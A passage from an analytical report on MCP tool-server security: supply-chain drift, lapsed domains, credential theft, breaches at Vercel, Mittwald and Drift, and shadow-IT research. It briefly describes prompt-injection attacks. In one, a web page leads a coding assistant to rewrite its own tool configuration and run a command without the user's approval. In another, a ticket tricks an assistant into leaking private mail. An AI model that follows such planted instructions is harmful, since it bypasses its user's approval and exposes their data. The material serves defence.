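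Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each server's approved text and reviewing the server again whenever the fingerprint no longer matches, along with a periodic check of the full catalogue. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that have changed most often would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers that later rewrote their descriptions. It would miss many more among new servers, which have no history to rank.

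The paper discloses that Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanning service that would benefit from demand for repeated checks. But Bharti released the data and code behind most of the figures, and the main result, that most entries are stable, does little to support constant scanning.

A larger limitation of both studies is that the registry does not store the tool descriptions that a server sends to the model. The registry's own description of a server is a blurb of at most 100 characters. The operator of a remote server can change the tool descriptions, or the code behind them, without touching the registry entry, and the server would still count among the stable three-quarters.

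### New code under a fixed version

A common precaution is to pin a server, which means telling the client to run one exact version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have stayed on the clean code. But a server also needs packages by other developers, called dependencies, and these can change even when the server's own version is pinned.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a tool server whose dependencies kept changing even though its configuration named one fixed release and nobody altered the configuration. James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found the changes on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP software kit itself.

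The cause was the launcher, a small program that downloads and runs a Python package from one line of configuration. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency and a fingerprint of its contents, but the launcher ignored it and used the server's looser list of requirements. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it could download newer versions of the dependencies from PyPI that met those requirements. The version number that an administrator would check stayed the same.

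Most new versions of a package are harmless, and many fix security faults. Zorz reports no malicious package on Corelight's workstation. The danger is that an attacker takes over a trusted package and publishes a harmful version. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes how attackers hijacked 18 npm packages in 2025, including some that the official MCP kit for TypeScript indirectly depends on. In June 2026, a self-spreading program on PyPI reached MCP-themed packages and targeted the keys that AI coding assistants use.

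Repositories often remove a hijacked release within hours, so frequent rebuilding increases the chance of downloading one before it is removed. Corelight's launcher had kept 19 builds of the same release of one server, about one every two days. If a hijacked dependency is online for two hours and a laptop rebuilds its server at a random time once every 48 hours, the laptop has about a 1 in 24 chance of downloading the bad version. In a company with 240 such laptops, about ten would download it. A compromised server can have access to important systems. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

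Corelight also reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public repository at every start, or at each installation or build. The sample is small and not random, so the two-thirds share may not hold for servers in general. But the review shows that users can have this problem even when they follow the instructions exactly.

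To test a remedy, Corelight froze five servers. It fixed each one to an exact state of the code, installed it once from a lock file, turned off update checks and started it without the downloading launcher. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times in total, and each one's package list always matched the list from the day it was installed.

Frozen code gets old. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected one the next morning. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, similarly recommends that companies pin community packages internally and review them again before moving to a new version. Either routine requires somebody to know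 that the server exists. An employee who froze an unsanctioned server and forgot about it would be safe from hijacked updates but miss every later fix.

*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers because they learned the servers' names from their training data. These servers have high-severity flaws that nobody is fixing. The employee may have only asked the agent to set up a connection, without choosing the server.

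### Lapsed domains

A remote server can also change hands without a new version or registry entry. Clients reach it through a hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service, and the operator has to keep paying for the domain. If the operator stops paying, someone else can buy the domain.

OX Security, the company behind the "always allow" test, looked for such addresses in 2026. It started with 15,465 servers in public registries and found 5,095 different hostnames among them. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by an OX researcher, reports that 2.3% of the hostnames (about 117) no longer resolved, so a client could not find a machine behind them. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. The article puts the number of registries at five, but Muncaster names three, so it is unclear which ones the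 sample covers.

Six out of 5,095 is a small share, and OX does not report whether any agents were still calling those addresses or that anyone had bought one of the domains for an attack. But the problem is serious for a company whose agent still calls one. A new owner of the domain would receive the agent's requests and could answer with any tools and descriptions it liked. The client would see the same address as before, and a fingerprint of the registry entry would still match because the entry would not have changed. A security team could detect the change only by watching the domain's ownership or the server's responses.

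### The dispute over the MCP software kits

Fake servers and hijacked updates both depend on a client running code it has received. In April 2026, OX Security argued that the official MCP software kits make this far too easy. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP and attributes it to a design decision by Anthropic rather than a coding error. According to Muncaster, OX finds the same decision in the kits for every supported programming language.

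The dispute concerns how a client starts a local server. The kit runs the command in the client's configuration without checking that the command starts a tool server, so it will run any command placed there. This is harmless if only the user can edit the configuration, but an outsider who can edit it can run commands on the machine.

OX found applications where this was possible. Some are online services that let users configure a tool server, which allows a stranger to run commands on the service's own machines. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying they ran commands on six live services owned by companies with paying customers. They also report more than 30 disclosures to developers and 10 entries rated high or critical in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

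An employee could also acquire an unsanctioned connector without deciding to install one, through a coding tool on their own machine. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the coding assistant that reads it. The assistant then proposes a change to its own tool-server configuration. In the coding tool Windsurf, the change took effect and its command ran without the developer's approval.

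Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected. TechTalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, gave much the same answer. ARMO, another security company, agreed with them. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that starting a local tool server is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm, and that companies should treat the two alike. Patch Day Alert considers this technically sound but says it doesn't address whether a designer who makes running unchecked commands the default shares responsibility when many developers then make the same mistake.

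Anthropic's reply is convincing for the support engineer's laptop. The engineer wants the client to start a program, and no check in the kit could distinguish a legitimate email server from postmark-mcp, since both start with an ordinary command. The reply is less convincing for online services. Their developers were directly at fault for accepting commands from strangers, but the same mistake in so many separate projects suggests that the kits give developers too little warning. A safer default, such as a list of permitted commands, would probably have prevented some of these cases without stopping anyone from running a local server.

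OX's figure of 150 million counts downloads, and a downloaded copy is exposed in this way only if someone untrusted can write its configuration. Its figure of "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper estimate rather than a direct measurement. The CVE entries and the tests on live services are better evidence that the problem is real, but they don't establish how common it is.

Muncaster reports that Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a flaw, so the developers of each affected project have had to fix it themselves. A company can install those fixes in the clients it manages, but a coding tool that an employee installed without approval gets them only if the employee updates it.

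## Where credentials go and how they are stolen

A tool server can lead to a breach even if its code is clean and up to date, because it needs a credential to reach the company's data, and that credential can be stolen. A thief who copies the support engineer's mailbox token can send requests straight to the mail provider. Those requests bypass both the model and the client, so no approval prompt appears.

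How much the thief gains depends on what kind of credential it is and where it was:

| Credential | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it opens | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key in a configuration file | Any program running under the employee's account; anyone with a copy of the file | Often until somebody revokes it | Whatever the key permits, sometimes a whole account | The employee or an administrator, at the service that issued it |
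| Token held by the client | The client, malware on the laptop and, for cloud clients, the vendor | Often minutes or hours, but the client can usually renew it | One server, if other servers reject it | The login service that issued it |
| Token held by an outside vendor | The vendor and anyone who breaks into its systems | Until it expires or somebody revokes the grant | Everything the employee agreed to | The employee or the company's administrator |
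| Caller's token that a server forwards | Every server that handles it | As long as the original | Any service that accepts it | The login service that issued it, which may not know about the forwarding |

### Keys in configuration files

The engineer's email server gets its mailbox token from the client's settings on the laptop. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), supports this arrangement by recommending that local servers take credentials "from the environment", meaning values available when the server starts, and not use the sign-in process designed for remote servers. In practice, these values often come from the client's plain-text settings file.

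Developers sometimes publish these files by accident when they upload a project to GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searched public GitHub for its report on 2025 and found 24,008 unique secrets (keys, passwords or tokens) written directly into MCP-related configuration files. It classed 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, as valid.

The count includes only distinct secrets, so a key that appears in ten files counts once. "Valid" presumably means the issuing service still accepted the key when GitGuardian tested it. The company's summary omits most other details of the method, including which files counted as MCP-related.

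Some of the other 91.2% are probably revoked keys or made-up examples, but others may open private systems that an outsider cannot test. GitGuardian reports that companies which prioritise only verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones. The 2,117 is therefore better read as a minimum. It also isn't a count of exposed companies, since a working key may belong to a student and give access only to a weather service.

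GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, more than a thousand times as many as in MCP files. Secrets in private systems may matter more to an employer. Internal code repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and 28% of incidents began entirely outside repositories, in places such as chat and ticketing systems.

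Employees who put keys in these files are often following instructions. GitGuardian notes that popular MCP setup guides recommend placing keys directly in configuration files or commands. AI coding tools may add to the leaks. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because a developer still decides what to upload.

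A leaked key can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

The company also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading program that stole credentials through npm packages in late 2025. The 6,943 compromised machines yielded 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine places per secret. Deleting a key from one settings file may therefore leave several copies behind. However, 59% of the machines were automated build systems, so these figures do not describe a typical employee's laptop.

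### Tokens held by the client

When the engineer signs in to the hosted ticket server through the browser, the client receives a token. This should be safer than a fixed key because it may expire within the hour and should work only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the server it wants a token for and each server to reject tokens issued for use elsewhere.

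The sign-in itself can leak credentials, however. To log in, a client first gets the location of the login service from the tool server. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the official Python kit did not always check this information, so a hostile server could make the client send its credentials to the attacker instead of the real service.

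The client would then send the client secret (the application's long-lived password), the one-time code produced by the user's approval, and the proof key that normally makes a stolen code useless. In a test, Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used these to obtain a valid token from the real service with all the application's permissions.

In the version of the sign-in that involves a person, the user still saw the genuine login page, so an employee could have checked the address carefully and approved the request anyway. Two other versions, for agents that run unattended, needed no approval from anyone. The flaw affected only applications that used the kit's own sign-in components to contact remote servers, so the engineer's local email server would not have triggered it.

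The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but the versions that run unattended stay vulnerable after the upgrade until a developer specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. A company whose application may have contacted a hostile server also has to change the client secret and revoke its tokens, because a software update does not cancel stolen credentials.

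### Vercel and Context.ai

The breach of the web host Vercel in spring 2026 involved tokens held by an outside vendor, Context.ai, which makes AI agents. In June 2025, Context.ai launched a self-serve office product whose agents could create documents and act in a user's other applications. According to the company's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of Vercel's paid suppliers would probably have missed the connection.

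In March 2026, an intruder entered Context.ai's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Context.ai says it stopped the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. On 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel and investigating further, it concluded that the intruder had also "likely" stolen OAuth tokens from some users. Until then, Context.ai had not identified these tokens as stolen, and closing a vendor's servers does not by itself cancel tokens that a thief has already copied.

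Vercel (2026) confirms that the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into an internal environment. The intruder then read customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application loads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to stop anyone reading its value later, but this was off by default, and the intruder obtained variables left unmarked.

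Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but did not publish a total. It advised customers to replace any exposed keys, because deleting a Vercel project does not disable a database password stored in it. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket confirmed that the attacker had not compromised Vercel's published npm packages. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

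Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, identified Context.ai as the vendor from the application identifier that Vercel had published. He matched the identifier to a Chrome extension that had disappeared from Google's store on 27 March. Vercel and Context.ai both confirm that Context.ai was the vendor, but neither says that the extension played a part in the theft. Its removal may simply have been part of closing the product.

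The security company Hudson Rock suggested that the break-in at Context.ai began with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions. It found records showing that an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had apparently been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included company credentials, so the explanation is plausible. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed, partly by Context.ai. But Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention it, and two days later Help Net Security wrote that the company had not yet explained how the attackers first got in.

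Trend Micro also reports that OpenAI warned one Vercel customer on 10 April about a leaked key. The customer said the key had existed only in Vercel. If so, it had leaked from Vercel at least nine days before the company disclosed the breach, but this is one person's account and does not show that Vercel already knew.

Accounts also differ on whether Vercel encrypted the unmarked variables. Trend Micro says it did not, while Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says the company encrypts all customer variables in storage. Rauch's version fits Vercel's report that the attacker "decrypted" them. The difference matters little for the affected customers because, even if the values were encrypted, the intruder had access to Vercel systems that could decrypt them.

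Context.ai writes that Vercel's Google Workspace configuration "appear[s] to have allowed" the employee to grant such broad permissions. Vercel's bulletin does not discuss its consent settings and attributes the origin of the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. The two accounts can both be true, because Context.ai lost the tokens, and a stricter setting at Vercel could have prevented the employee from creating a token with such broad access.

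Use of a stolen token like this is also hard to detect, because the requests appear to the provider to come from an application that the employee approved. Trend Micro points out that a thief with an OAuth token does not need the user's password and can keep using the token after the user changes the password.

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Drift was an AI chat product for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. Attackers used the stolen tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the records for more credentials. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Many of them had deliberately chosen Drift and connected it to Salesforce, so a rule against unapproved AI services would have done little to protect them, though it might have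 prevented the Context.ai grant.

### Forwarded tokens and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The support engineer's assistant can become one even if nobody steals a token. A customer's ticket might contain instructions to look up a private message in the engineer's mailbox and include it in the reply. If the assistant follows them, it uses the engineer's access to give the customer a message that the customer could not have read directly. The mail provider receives a permitted request with a valid token.

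A tool server can make a similar mistake. Suppose the hosted ticket server forwards the engineer's token to the ticket database instead of using a separate credential. The database then records the request as the engineer's own, which makes a later investigation harder. If the ticket server also fails to check which service the token is for, an unrelated service that holds one of the engineer's tokens might be able to use it to read the tickets.

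Model Context Protocol rules ban this kind of forwarding. A server that needs data from another service must obtain a separate token for it. Some servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single registration. If the engineer has already approved that registration, an attacker's client could use the earlier approval to get a token without the engineer being asked again. The rules therefore require such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

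Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers in the official registry and flagged 98 of them (0.68%) for forwarding a caller's token. In a hand-checked sample of 42 of these findings, 33 were correct, which lowers the estimate to 0.54%. Forwarding or a related fault, in which servers give themselves overly broad access, appeared in 2.09% of remotely hosted servers and 1.25% of locally installed ones. Forwarding is more serious on a remote server because the operator's machines handle the token.

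The 0.54% rate excludes false alarms but does not account for cases the scanner missed, and there may be many. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had passed and found that two forwarded tokens. If those files were typical of the roughly 249,000 in the study, the scanner would have missed forwarding in about 4,000 files, far more than the number of servers it flagged. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and several missed files could belong to one server, but the published rate could still be much too low.

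Developers can also break the rules without meaning to. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, covers five flaws that the maintainers disclosed in the official TypeScript kit on 20 October 2026. One let servers accept tokens that a login service had issued for a different service. As with the Python flaw, developers had to change a setting as well as install the update. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, writes that many MCP developers still omit the check that prevents this, and the matching client-side step. The client-side step has been required since June 2025.

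### Mittwald and other breaches of companies' own servers

Even if the engineer's company reasonably decided to allow only official tool servers, run by suppliers it already uses, attackers could still steal credentials. Mittwald, a German web host, ran a server that let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in that server to read customers' session tokens, which keep users logged in.

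*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises Mittwald's timeline of the attack. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October, the attacker registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November, switched the server off and eventually counted 56 compromised customer projects.

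Each stolen token gave the attacker the same access to mStudio and its projects as the token's owner. Two-factor authentication did not help because, as David explains, a service issues a session token after it has checked the password and the second factor. The attacker obtained no passwords. Mittwald revoked all tokens and blocked customers' API keys, the fixed keys that programs use to log in, as a precaution.

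When KIberblick published *Mittwald* (2026) on 13 November, the company had not explained the flaw or released the full report it had promised. Mittwald had found no sign that anyone had published customer data, but it was telling customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes. The tool server was still offline. On the night before 12 November, attackers had also exploited a separate flaw in Mittwald's website. Mittwald said it found no access to internal systems in that attack.

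Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the first attacker used AI tools, because some steps were only seconds apart. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company offered no other evidence and that conventional scripts can also work faster than a person. Rauch made a similar suggestion about the Vercel attacker, also citing speed.

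A company that had approved Mittwald's server would have been just as exposed as one whose employee had connected it without asking. Mittwald emailed the customers who had used the server and advised them to replace any database, mail or other credentials stored in their projects. Approval would have helped only with the response, because a security team with a record of the connection could have acted on that warning.

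Tool servers that a company builds for internal use can also be insecure. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) describes a server in Chainstack's development systems that required no login and had full administrative rights over a group of machines there. The attacker later used compromised machine identities, the credentials programs use to log in to each other, to reach parts of the live systems and query a customer database.

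Attackers are looking for exposed servers of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the cloud-security company Wiz recorded credential theft and other attacks on decoy systems, some of them MCP servers. Attacks on decoys don't show how often attackers succeed against real companies.

### Remedies and their limits

Narrow scopes limit what a thief or a misled agent can do with a token, even if nobody notices the theft. A thief with a read-only mailbox token could still read the engineer's messages. KIberblick advises people who use connections like Mittwald's to check whether they can restrict the token to individual projects or to read-only access. That works only if the service offers the choice and the job doesn't require broader access.

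Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. Under MCP's rules, login services "should" issue them. The services must also replace the renewal token at each use for clients that cannot reliably keep a secret of their own, such as desktop applications, so a stolen copy may soon stop working. These measures work best against a token that leaks once, for instance in a log file. They are less useful when the attacker controls a system that keeps receiving new tokens, or can act within seconds, as the Mittwald attacker apparently did.

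Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both let administrators block outside applications until someone has reviewed them. If Context.ai is right about Vercel's settings, requiring administrator consent could have turned the Vercel employee's "Allow All" into a request for approval. Trend Micro recommends treating every OAuth application as a supplier, with an initial review and periodic renewal. These reviews do not cover a fixed key that an employee creates in a service's settings and pastes into a file, and approving a vendor does not guarantee that it will protect its tokens.

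After a theft, the company has to find and cancel the stolen credential. WorkOS's *Cross App Access (XAA)* explains why this is difficult when employees connect applications one by one. The employer's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, mostly records that an employee signed in to a work application, but it does not record that an AI client can now act as that employee there. An administrator may have to search each application separately to revoke the access, or look through logs for signs that it was granted.

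MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization is meant to centralize these decisions by letting an administrator approve a tool server once for chosen groups of staff. When an employee logs in to the client with a company account, the client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider and presents it to the tool server's login service, which issues an access token. The employee does not see a consent screen for each server. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, this also makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

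Access then follows the employee's job, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes how it can change as people join, move between departments or leave. In the support engineer's case, the company could enable the hosted ticket server for the support team and remove it for everyone at once if the operator was breached. Access tokens already issued might still work until they expired, so short token lifetimes remain useful.

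The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the tool server all support it. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code, and the servers included those of Asana, Atlassian and Figma. A small developer's server may never support it, and the local email server on the engineer's laptop takes its key from a settings file instead. The extension also would not have governed the Context.ai grant, which went through Google's own OAuth system.

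The July 2026 specification also tightened the ordinary sign-in process. The Agentic AI Foundation says clients must now check which login service sent a response, if the response identifies it, and must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. This addresses the kind of confusion that the Python flaw allowed, but authorization itself is still optional.

*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network-security software vendor Tigera, argues that the new rules improve how a client proves its identity to a server but don't address whether each request should be allowed. If the engineer's assistant follows instructions in a customer's ticket, its request carries a valid, short-lived token from the right login service, so the sign-in rules would not stop it. The company would need a separate check on what the assistant is doing, such as a gateway.

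## What shadow IT and browser extensions have shown

The support engineer connected a mailbox to an AI assistant to save hours of copying and probably never thought of it as a security decision. Employees were adding their own tools to company systems long before AI agents existed, and researchers have studied why they do it and how employers respond. Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, are a closer technical precedent. People install them as casually as they install tool servers, and attackers have exploited them for years.

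### Why employees bypass IT

Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, define the term broadly enough to include a spreadsheet macro that someone writes without permission. They also note that some users aren't working around an obstacle, such as a team that coordinates through WhatsApp because colleagues expect it. Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, analysed an organisational database of unapproved software and found that the most used kinds were utility tools, content applications and "greynet" programs, which use evasive techniques to get through a company's network.

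van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, asked employees for their reasons. They surveyed 450 people at a Dutch professional-services firm with more than 5,000 staff and interviewed 32. Ten of the 32 said that they needed a function the approved tools lacked. Eight cited habit, five described getting around something that blocked their work, and four said that a client required the tool. The most widespread kind of shadow IT reached 63% of survey respondents.

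The main benefit people reported from unofficial tools was efficiency, which eight interviewees mentioned, while three mentioned lower costs. Most also knew the dangers, with 23 raising data leaks and 14 raising malware. The researchers call this difference between what people know and what they do an "awareness-action gap". More training about risks might therefore change behavior less than a security team would hope, although 17 interviewees did not know the firm's policy at all.

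Employees at the firm could submit a tool for approval through an online service desk, which checked matters such as the vendor and the licence, but few did. One interviewee said, "I don't even know who IT is", and described a request as a negotiation that could end in a refusal and leave a client project undone. Installing the tool quietly avoided that risk.

These results come from a single firm, and the respondents volunteered after about 2,000 people were invited. Nobody from the IT department agreed to an interview. The survey dates from spring 2023, before MCP existed. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives much the same reasons in *Shadow IT*, its July 2023 guidance for organisations of all kinds: missing functions, slow request procedures and difficulty sharing data with outsiders. The guidance adds that some staff don't realise they are creating a risk, and that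 malicious intent is rare.

Employees seem to use unapproved AI for similar reasons. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the agency thinks employees turn to such tools when approved ones fall short or when policies are unclear or too restrictive. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that nearly 40% of workers prefer outside AI tools for their features. IBM sells AI systems to companies, so it benefits if employers respond by buying better ones.

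A company that approves a good AI product can still give its staff a reason to install unsanctioned connectors for it. If the approved assistant cannot reach the ticket database, an engineer has to copy text by hand. Installing a free tool server takes minutes and removes that work.

### What bans and approved alternatives achieved

Haag and Eckhardt expect blocking shadow IT to backfire. An employee who turns to it because official tools get in the way faces a bigger obstacle once the company blocks the substitute, and may hide the next one. Hidden use would be worse for security because the company can no longer see what it needs to protect. Haag and Eckhardt present this argument as a hypothesis and ask researchers to test it, though other writers often repeat it as an established result.

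The Dutch firm provides some evidence on both sides. It compared the software in use against a blocklist and emailed people who broke the rules. One interviewee said that when the firm blocked a website, people who needed it would use a phone, another device or another browser. However, 76% of survey respondents said they did not use private devices or personal email for work, even though nearly everyone could have evaded the rules that way.

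Approved alternatives did not solve the problem either. The firm provided well-supported cloud storage, yet employees still reported using Google Drive, Dropbox and WeTransfer. van Acken and colleagues suggest that employees carried over habits from their private lives. A company probably has to offer an approved tool before employees get used to another one, which is difficult with connectors because new ones appear every week.

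The firm also tried a measure between a ban and free choice, requiring anyone installing unofficial software to type in a reason first. One interviewee always wrote that the software was for a client project. The prompt left a record but apparently did not make that person reconsider, much as repeated approval prompts in an AI client lose their effect.

The NCSC recommends removing the causes of shadow IT by avoiding unnecessary restrictions, answering requests quickly and giving staff access to unusual services under controls that the company can tighten later. It also recommends a no-blame approach, since punishing one person discourages colleagues from admitting what they use. The guidance includes no measurements of how well these steps work.

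Once a company finds an unofficial system, it can shut it down, replace it, hand it to the IT department or leave it with the team that built it. The company can still oversee a system it leaves with the team. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017) studied how companies divide the work between the IT department and business teams, and found that a formal division turns shadow IT into controlled, "business-managed" IT. In the support engineer's case, the support team might keep and maintain the order-lookup script that a colleague wrote, while IT issues the script's credential and limits what it can access.

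### The dispute over unapproved AI

Surveys find that unapproved AI use is common, but their estimates vary. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites late-2025 Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. More than half said they did so every week. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a figure of 27% for government professionals. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the populations and questions differ. Neither figure measures connector use, because someone who only pasted a paragraph into a chatbot would also be counted.

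*The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026), published by Digitalisation World, cites a survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog, in which about 51% of respondents said they connect AI tools to other systems without IT approval. The figure is only a rough sign that the practice is widespread, because "other systems" could mean a customer database or a calendar, and BlackFog sells protection against data theft.

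People who favour approved tools over bans argue that strict rules drive use out of sight. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that the organisations with the fewest incidents will be those that offer simple, approved ways to use AI. DNV sells security services and offers no data to support this prediction. The best figure supporting the argument comes from the *Shadow AI White Paper* (2024), based on a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Germany. Half of those who used unapproved AI said they would continue even if their company banned it, though some would presumably behave differently under an actual ban with penalties.

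On the other side, Matthias Haas, chief technology officer of IGEL, argues that policies work only when a company can see which AI services people use and has technical controls at the point of access. SC Media UK's *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement* reports his argument and calls the problem an opportunity for firms that sell ongoing monitoring. IGEL also has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells software for employees' computers. Haas offers no measurements, but the Dutch interviews support part of his claim, since a written policy cannot do much by itself when 17 of 32 people don't know it.

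The NCSC, which has no product to sell, partly agrees with both positions. ITPro's headline describes its September 2026 advice as a call for a "crackdown". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency wants organisations to reduce shadow AI but does not expect them to eliminate it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations can't hope to block every AI tool. He recommended open discussion of the tools staff want and clear limits on their use.

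Much of this dispute concerns websites, but blocks on connectors are harder to evade. An employee who cannot open a chatbot on a work laptop can open it on a phone. If the company's mail service refuses OAuth grants to unreviewed applications, however, changing devices doesn't help, because the block applies to the mailbox itself. The Vercel breach is better evidence for this kind of enforcement than anything Haas cites. An employee could still forward messages to a private account, so blocking grants without offering a substitute may replace a visible connection with forwarding that the company doesn't see.

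### How browser extensions failed

Browser extensions have gone through the same cycle on a much larger scale. An extension can block advertisements, correct spelling or record a video call, and anyone can install one from Google's Chrome Web Store in a few clicks. Many need access to every page the user visits, so Chrome warns that the extension can "read and change all your data on all websites". That includes webmail, customer databases and anything else the employee is signed in to. Chrome shows the same warning for useful and malicious extensions, so it does little to help users tell them apart.

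A user's permission also remains in force when an extension's code or owner changes. Chrome updates extensions automatically, so harmful code can reach users as quickly as security fixes. The original developer may also sell the extension. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had more than two million users when its developer handed it to an unknown buyer in June 2020. The buyer inherited the permissions users had granted under the first developer, without users being asked again. A later version included tracking code, and Google removed the extension and disabled installed copies in February 2021.

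Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, measured how long three kinds of extensions stayed in the store: those Google had removed for containing malware, those it had removed for breaking its policies, and those with known vulnerabilities. They used historical records of the store from July 2020 to February 2023, when it held almost 125,000 extensions.

| Group | Users | Average time in the store |
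|---|---|---|
| Contained malware | 280 million | 380 days |
| Broke store policies | 63 million | – |
| Had a known vulnerability | 3 million | 1,248 days |

The user totals add up the figures for each extension, so someone who installed two bad ones counts twice. The malware figures depend on Google's own decisions and leave out anything it had not caught. Even so, malicious extensions stayed available for an average of 380 days, which is long enough to become part of someone's daily work, and one stayed available for about eight and a half years.

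The study found that users did not rate the problem extensions lower than others, presumably because most of them noticed nothing wrong. Ratings, like GitHub stars for tool servers, were therefore a poor guide to safety. About 60% of extensions had never received an update, and half of the extensions with a known vulnerability were still available and still vulnerable two years after its disclosure.

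### The Cyberhaven hijack

An attacker can take over an extension that users have already installed, without buying it. Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, lost control of its extension this way in December 2024. By the company's account, an employee received an email on 24 December that appeared to come from Google and warned that the extension would soon be removed from the extension store. The link led to Google's real authorization page, where the employee gave an outside application permission to manage the company's extensions.

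The attacker gained control of the extension through an OAuth grant, without ever learning the employee's password. The account had two-factor authentication and Google's extra protection for high-risk users, but the consent page did not require a second factor. A grant to an AI service can give someone control of a mailbox in the same way.

The attacker uploaded a malicious version, which passed Google's review. It ran in customers' browsers for about 25 hours over Christmas and tried to steal login sessions, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts. The extension had about 400,000 users, but only browsers that updated during those hours received the malicious version. Cyberhaven removed that version within an hour of discovering it, and automatic updates then distributed a clean replacement. Researchers linked the attack to a wider campaign against more than 30 extensions with about 2.6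 million users in total.

Cyberhaven's customers had often installed the extension on purpose, as a security product for their whole staff. A review of the company and the extension's previous version would have found both legitimate.

### An extension that collected AI conversations

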